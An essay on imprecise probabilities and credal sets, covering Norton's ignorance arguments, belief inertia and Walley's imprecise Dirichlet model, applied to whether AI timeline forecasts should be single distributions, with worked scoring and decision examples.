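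Benétreau-Dupin replies that the person's beliefs are only what all the distributions share. The distributions in the vacuous set share no probability for France, so someone with this set doesn't believe in France to degree 1/3 or any other degree. This seems a good answer to the complaint that this person holds every belief at once.

Norton's negation test is harder to answer. An ignorant person should believe a proposition as much as she disbelieves it, so her state should stay the same if we swap every proposition with its negation. The vacuous set's probability ranges pass this test, because A and not-A both range from 0 to 1. But Norton also applies it to each distribution in the set. One of these gives each of Keynes's three countries a probability of 1/3. If we replace the probability of every proposition with that of its negation, each country gets 2/3, for a total of 2, while "France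 or Ireland" gets only 1/3. The result isn't a probability distribution, so no credal set can contain it.

Benétreau-Dupin argues that we should reformulate this test or drop it. In the reformulated test, whenever one member of the set gives a proposition some probability, another member must give it 1 minus that probability. The second member can differ between propositions, whereas Norton requires a single counterpart for all propositions. The vacuous set passes the new test.

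The new test is too weak to identify ignorance on its own. Benétreau-Dupin acknowledges that a set with only the probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 for a proposition passes, while one with 0.1 and 0.8 fails. The test checks whether a set is balanced between a proposition and its negation, which is little indication of how much the person knows. But Norton's version requires something that no additive function can provide when there are three or more outcomes. It will persuade people who already reject additivity, but it gives Joyce little reason to do so, since on Joyce's account the individual distributions aren't separate beliefs.

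### Belief inertia

A more practical argument for credal sets is that Bayes's rule applies to each member, whereas Norton has no complete rule for updating I. But no amount of evidence narrows the vacuous set's range of probabilities, a problem called belief inertia. After a run of heads, the probability of another head rises in some members and falls in others. Whatever the results of a thousand tosses, one member will then give heads on the next toss a probability of 1 and another will give it 0, so the range is still 0 to 1.

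An obvious response is to remove the distributions that learn in perverse ways. For a coin of unknown bias, Bradley considers a set of well-behaved priors (a prior is a distribution that someone has before seeing the evidence). Each of these has a starting probability of heads, g, and a stubbornness, s. After h heads in n tosses, its probability of another head is

(h + sg)/(n + s).

This is the answer we would get by adding s imaginary tosses, a share g of them heads, to the real ones. With enough real tosses, the imaginary ones hardly matter, so the answer from each of these priors approaches the coin's true chance of heads.

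Evidence still doesn't narrow the set's range of probabilities for heads on the next toss. Vallinder supposes that a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, which is strong evidence that it is close to fair. A prior that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.501 if its stubbornness is 2, but only to 0.8996 if its stubbornness is a million. However long the tossing goes on, the set contains even more stubborn priors, so the range is still 0 to 1.

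Joyce accepts this result, writing that "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". On this view, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also doesn't know how the tosses should change her mind. Bradley agrees about the vacuous set, and regards its inertia as the correct response to complete ignorance. But someone who knows that she is watching repeated tosses of one coin isn't completely ignorant, and it is hard to believe that 1,000 tosses should teach her nothing about the next one.

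Joyce also mentions, but does not endorse, excluding priors that start very close to 0 or 1. Vallinder proves that this doesn't help. If the starting probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the range still includes every value between 0.1 and 0.9 after any number of tosses, because there are stubborn priors throughout the interval.

Vallinder argues that the problem affects far more than coins. Joyce's rule is to include every distribution compatible with the evidence, and before we have any evidence that is nearly all of them. Almost every belief would then start with the range 0 to 1 and be liable to get stuck there. We could exclude more distributions, but we would have no evidence for doing so, which is what Joyce objects to in the principle of indifference. People who defend a single distribution also have to explain what is wrong with stubborn priors, but at worst their view permits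 someone to adopt one, while Joyce's rule requires everyone to include them.

### Walley's remedy

Walley's solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, leaves the starting probabilities free but caps the stubbornness at a value L. After h successes in n trials, the formula for a single prior gives probabilities of another success that range from h/(n + L), for priors that start near 0 with stubbornness L, to (h + L)/(n + L), for priors that start near 1 with the same stubbornness.

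Before any trials, this range is 0 to 1 whatever the value of L. After n trials, its width is L/(n + L), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

| Cap on stubbornness (L) | 7 successes in 10 | 70 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.06 to 0.97 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| No cap | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The model also deals with a form of partition dependence. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, presents Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles, from which six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. We want the probability of red on a future draw, but we aren't told how many colours to count. If we put equal weight on k colours, the natural extension of Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1)/(6 + k). This is 1/4 if we distinguish only red and not red, 1/5 with four colours, and 1/8 with ten. The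 imprecise Dirichlet model with L = 2 gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8 however we divide up the other colours.

Walley makes it a general requirement that our inferences not depend on how we list the possible outcomes. Objective Bayesian methods, which use formal rules to choose a single prior, don't meet it.

### What the cap concedes

Bradley sees a conflict between coherence, learning and invariance. A single distribution can satisfy de Finetti's strict standard of coherence and can learn, but the probabilities it assigns depend on how we describe the outcomes. The vacuous set is fully invariant and satisfies Walley's weaker standard of coherence, but it can't learn. The imprecise Dirichlet model satisfies the weaker standard, learns, and gives the same results when we rename or merge categories.

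It does this by assuming more than a completely ignorant person knows. The order of the trials makes no difference under any of its priors, and this limits some probabilities. For example, the probability of getting one head and one tail in the next two tosses can't exceed 1/2, whereas under the vacuous set it could take any value. The model therefore represents a person who knows what kind of process she is watching but not how it will turn out.

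The trials don determine the value of L, so it is a further assumption. After 7 successes in 10, someone with L = 2 would pay up to 58 cents for a one-dollar bet on another success, while someone with L = 10 would pay only 35. Bradley treats this as a difference in how cautious people are, which he thinks principles of rationality shouldn't settle. L fits naturally into Levi's theory, because Levi distinguishes what a person takes to be certain from her commitments about how evidence should change her beliefs. The choice of L is more awkward for Joyce. Vallinder concludes that once the choice of credal set is largely subjective, the case for using a set instead of a subjectively chosen single distribution is much weaker.

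That conclusion is right about the starting point, but a badly chosen L has a limited effect when there are many trials. After 70 successes in 100 trials, caps of 2 and 10 give fairly similar ranges. The choice matters far more for events that have rarely or never happened, and for these it may also be unclear what counts as a trial. For an AI milestone that nobody has reached, we could count years of research, separate projects or doublings of computing power, and each would give a different n.

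## Whether an AI timeline forecast should be a single distribution

Nobody can estimate the date of an AI milestone by counting past trials, so forecasters extrapolate trends in what AI systems can do and adjust for what the trends leave out.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

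The range of 35–65% could be one imprecise belief that the group shares, or the spread between authors who each have an exact number. The second reading fits the group's habits better. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), each author published a separate forecast. The group used three methods to estimate when AI could replace a company's human software engineers, based on the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue. Each author chose weights for the three methods, and the model combined them into one distribution.

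The authors then adjusted the results by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% probability of reaching this milestone by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Halstead's reasons, such as unknown problems with the model, support a lower number, but it is hard to see how they could justify 60% rather than 57%.

Some forecasters deliberately give less precise probabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". This may reflect an imprecise belief or be a rough report of a more exact one.

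### Wide forecasts and imprecise forecasts

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) shows how wide a single distribution can be. Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Ord imagines a policymaker summing up such a distribution as "you have no idea when it will happen". He thinks this is a pretty good summary, although it understates how much information the distribution contains.

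Ord's distribution has a single median, 2038, however wide it is. Arrival is equally likely before and after that year, so someone who bet on this basis would pay up to 50 cents for a one-dollar bet on either side. Suppose instead that someone's credal set gives arrival by 2038 a probability between 0.35 and 0.65, with medians from 2033 to 2050. She can decline both bets at 50 cents. She need not spread her probability over more years than Ord does, but she has no single answer to whether arrival is more likely before or after 2038.

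A forecast can also be narrow and imprecise. Someone might be sure that a milestone will arrive in 2031 or 2032 but have no view on which year is more likely.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, distinguishes imprecision from a wider interval and from expecting to change your mind after more thought. A little extra evidence shows the difference, as the extra cent did in the earlier coin bets. If Ord's probability for arrival by 2038 rises from 0.50 to 0.51, arrival by then becomes more likely than not. A forecaster whose range moves from 0.35–0.65 to 0.36–0.66 still can't say whether arrival by then is more likely than later or no arrival.

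The difference also affects how we should respond to disagreement. Ord suggests that we could do a lot worse than mixing the forecasts of three prominent experts who disagree. But the result depends on how we weight them. Suppose two experts use the same method and give a milestone an 80% chance by some date, while a third uses a different method and gives 20%. Weighting the experts equally makes the probability 60%, while weighting the methods equally makes it 50%. This is partition dependence again, with opinions instead of outcomes. A credal set can include both of these probabilities as well as the experts' own.

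### Evidence without a unique answer

Norton's argument about complete ignorance doesn't rule out any of these single distributions. Unlike the person in the 1-to-40-year example, AI forecasters have measurements of how capabilities have changed over time. These measurements are grounds for preferring some descriptions and dates to others, so forecasters have no reason to give every date the ignorance value I.

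But evidence may not support a single distribution. The August update includes a simple model that shows where the evidence has gaps. Its main quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift minus 1 grows exponentially in the model, because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the update's authors, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that AI could replace the engineers at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

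Surveys of employees at Anthropic suggested a faster doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The group's full model also had a median required uplift of 32, although the authors expected the true figure to be a little lower. These alternatives change the waiting time from August 2026 considerably:

| Uplift required | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
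|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 32 | 17 months | 25 months |

A precise forecaster assigns a probability to each combination of inputs and gets one distribution. An imprecise forecaster assigns only the probabilities she has reasons for. If she can't say how much to trust the surveys against the colleagues, she keeps several weightings and gets several medians.

Without repeated trials to which she could apply the imprecise Dirichlet model, a forecaster has to judge which inputs to allow, and the edges of her range will be somewhat arbitrary too. DiGiovanni admits this but argues that two rough boundaries are less arbitrary than one exact number. That is plausible when she can give reasons for excluding the values outside the boundaries, but much less convincing if she chose the boundaries by the same kind of guess that she refused to make about the median.

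### The argument with AI forecasters

DiGiovanni debated this question in 2025 with people who make or use AI forecasts, in discussion of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. DiGiovanni advised forecasters to notice when two values for a median seem equally defensible. A forecaster who is torn between 40 and 50, and either has no reason to prefer one or cannot weigh the reasons on each side, should report the whole range from 40 to 50. DiGiovanni still considered some dates unreasonable, such as a median of 2060 for artificial general intelligence, because progress was already too fast.

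One participant objected that this was an argument against giving medians for any unprecedented event. The participant said that events differ only in how unprecedented they are, and that forecasters had done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions, but granted that AI might be the most unprecedented event anyone has tried to predict. DiGiovanni agreed that the difference is one of degree, and concluded that the range should widen as the event becomes less like anything forecasters have been tested on.

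In a different defence, one of the scenario's authors agreed that nobody can pin down the inputs very precisely, but valued numerical models because they offer new ways to think about the question and show the reasoning behind a forecast. DiGiovanni replied that if the forecaster's beliefs are imprecise, a numerical range would represent them more faithfully.

Readers can change the inputs in Kokotajlo's model and see how much the forecast changes, which they couldn't do if he had offered only an impression. But they can't tell from the published median which inputs he had good reasons for and which he chose almost arbitrarily. A forecaster could keep the model and report the median it gives for each set of inputs she considers defensible.

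The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that it is hard to combine so many considerations without a quantitative framework, though it grants that its overall forecasts rest partly on intuition. This argument supports using numbers, but it doesn't settle how many distributions to use, because a credal set is also quantitative.

### Whether precision carries information

If forecasters' probabilities were mostly noise beyond a certain level of precision, rounding them to that level wouldn't make them less accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If events that get a forecast of 63% happen 63% of the time, rounding to 60% worsens the average score by 0.03², or 0.0009. Rounding to 50% worsens it by 0.13², or about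 0.017.

Political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues applied this kind of test to a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. They found that coarse rounding made forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. So on such questions, people can extract more information than a few broad categories would preserve.

Gregory Lewis makes a related argument. Forecasters have done better than chance in geopolitics, so Lewis infers that similar guesses about which actions are better should beat having no guess. DiGiovanni replies that a range isn't a random guess, and that success in one field is only limited evidence about another. We might trust forecasters to the nearest 5% on elections but only to the nearest 30% on an event unlike any before it. DiGiovanni is mainly concerned with the far future, where forecasters get no feedback. AI timelines are a less extreme case,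 because forecasters can check their shorter-term predictions.

Those checks give some support to the doubt about whether skill at geopolitical forecasting carries over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

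This doesn't show that they should have used ranges, since a range around the same estimates could also have been too low. It is also unclear how much short-term accuracy tells us about when a larger milestone will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark results and still have different timelines, because one thinks benchmarks are a worse guide to human-level AI.

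Nobody can repeat the rounding test on the milestone itself, because the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher is only one question. In the example above, it would take about 4,000 independent questions to distinguish the loss from rounding 63% to 60% from chance at the usual two standard errors, and about 220 if the forecast were rounded to 50%.

Exact forecasts have the advantage that they can fail clearly. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based distribution from August gave a probability of under 4% that AI would speed up AI progress by at least 1.7 times by November. A report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and Lifland and colleagues drastically shortened their timelines and started looking for what was wrong with the model. If they had used a credal set that gave this result probabilities from 4% to 50%, they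 would have had less reason to think the model was wrong.

### Scoring a range

Forecasts that are ranges are harder to score than single probabilities. One option is to score both ends of the range and take the average. If someone forecasts 0.3 to 0.6, the average Brier score is 0.325 if the milestone arrives and 0.225 if it doesn't. A single forecast of 0.45 would have scored 0.3025 and 0.2025, which is lower, and therefore better, in both cases. Under this rule, a forecaster who cares about her score should never give the range.

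Other scoring rules have a similar problem. Suppose a rule penalizes the range by *a* if the milestone arrives and by *b* if it doesn't. A single probability *q* has Brier penalties of (1 − *q*)² and *q*² in those two cases, so their square roots always sum to 1.

If √a + √b is at least 1, some single probability scores at least as well as the range in both cases. If √a + √b is less than 1, the range scores better than some single probability in both cases, so a forecaster who holds that probability would improve her score by reporting the range instead. A rule that extends the Brier score to ranges therefore either gives nobody a reason to report this range or rewards some people for misreporting an exact belief.

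The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield uses such considerations to argue that if accuracy is all that matters, rationality can't require imprecise beliefs. Her argument is strong against anyone who says that ranges are more accurate, but weaker against Joyce, who thinks that a belief should also match how specific the evidence is. DiGiovanni similarly denies that we can tell which beliefs are rational from performance alone.

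That reply works better for private beliefs than for published forecasts, since people who rely on a forecaster want to know how good her record is. They can partly check this if she answers enough questions. Of 100 events to which she gives a probability of 0.3 to 0.6, roughly 30 to 60 should happen. But someone who always answers "0 to 1" also passes this test, so readers have to decide how much to penalise wide ranges, and no fact about the events settles that.

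### Acting on a range

Suppose a project pays 10 if an AI milestone arrives by a given date and nothing otherwise. A funder gives that a probability of 0.3 to 0.6, so the expected payoff is between 3 and 6. Under maximality, she prefers funding the project to not funding it only if funding has the higher expected value under every distribution in her credal set.

If the project costs 2, its expected value after costs runs from 1 to 4, so she should fund it. If it costs 7, the value runs from −4 to −1, so she should not. If it costs 4, the value runs from −1 to 2, and maximality permits either choice. A funder with a single estimate of 0.45 would expect a gain of 0.5 at that cost and fund it.

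The range therefore makes a difference only when the cost is between 3 and 6. The funder could add another rule for those cases, but different rules give different answers. If she cautiously picks the option with the better worst-case expected value, she refuses at a cost of 4, because funding might have an expected loss of 1. Under minimax regret, which DiGiovanni mentions as a possible alternative, she picks the option that could turn out worse than the other by the smallest expected amount. At a cost of 4, that amount is at most 1 for funding and at most 2 for refusing, so she funds. In this example, minimax regret leads her to fund at any cost below 4.5, the same threshold she would get from a single estimate of 0.45. A funder who always used it here would gain nothing by having a range.

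Adam Elga argues that the freedom to refuse bets is a fault. In his example, someone is offered two bets on the same proposition, one after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming. The first loses $10 if the proposition is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

For a person with a single probability p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and the second is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking. For a person whose probability is a range from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet is worth between −$2.50 and $7.50, and maximality permits her to refuse each one when it is offered. Elga thinks a rational person would never refuse both.

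Jake Chandler replies that Elga hasn't justified so strong a principle, and that at least one way of deciding with a set of distributions satisfies a slightly weaker version of it. Another response applies maximality to whole plans. Accepting both bets is $5 better than refusing both under every distribution, so she should rule out the plan of refusing both.

This avoids the loss, but once she has refused the first bet, she has to accept the second, even though she could have refused it if it had been offered alone. Elga finds this hard to justify, because the refused bet no longer affects what she can win or lose. The requirement seems tolerable for a funder who can consider all her options together. Suppose a second project costs 4.5 and pays 10 if the milestone does *not* arrive by the date. On its own, its expected value runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so maximality permits her to refuse it, just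 as it permits her to refuse the first project at a cost of 4. Together the two projects cost 8.5 and pay 10 whatever happens, a guaranteed gain of 1.5. A funder who reviews applications one at a time could turn down both, but she would see that she can't justify this if she planned them as a portfolio.

Another complaint is that maximality permits too much. DiGiovanni accepts that it gives very little guidance to someone who wants to improve the whole long-term future, and suggests choosing among the permitted options on other moral grounds. That is little help to a funder who cares only about the project's payoff, since maximality permits her to act on either 0.35 or 0.45.

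Many plans for AI are less sensitive than this. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and that transformative AI has about a 20% chance of arriving first, so writing a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Suppose instead that the distributions in a credal set give chances from 20% to 65%, so that the book keeps between 35% and 80% of its value. If a quicker project is worth 30% as much as a book that comes out in time, the author should write the book under every distribution in the set. If the quicker project is worth 50% as much, some distributions favor the book and others favor the project, and she would need better evidence about timelines or some other reason to choose.
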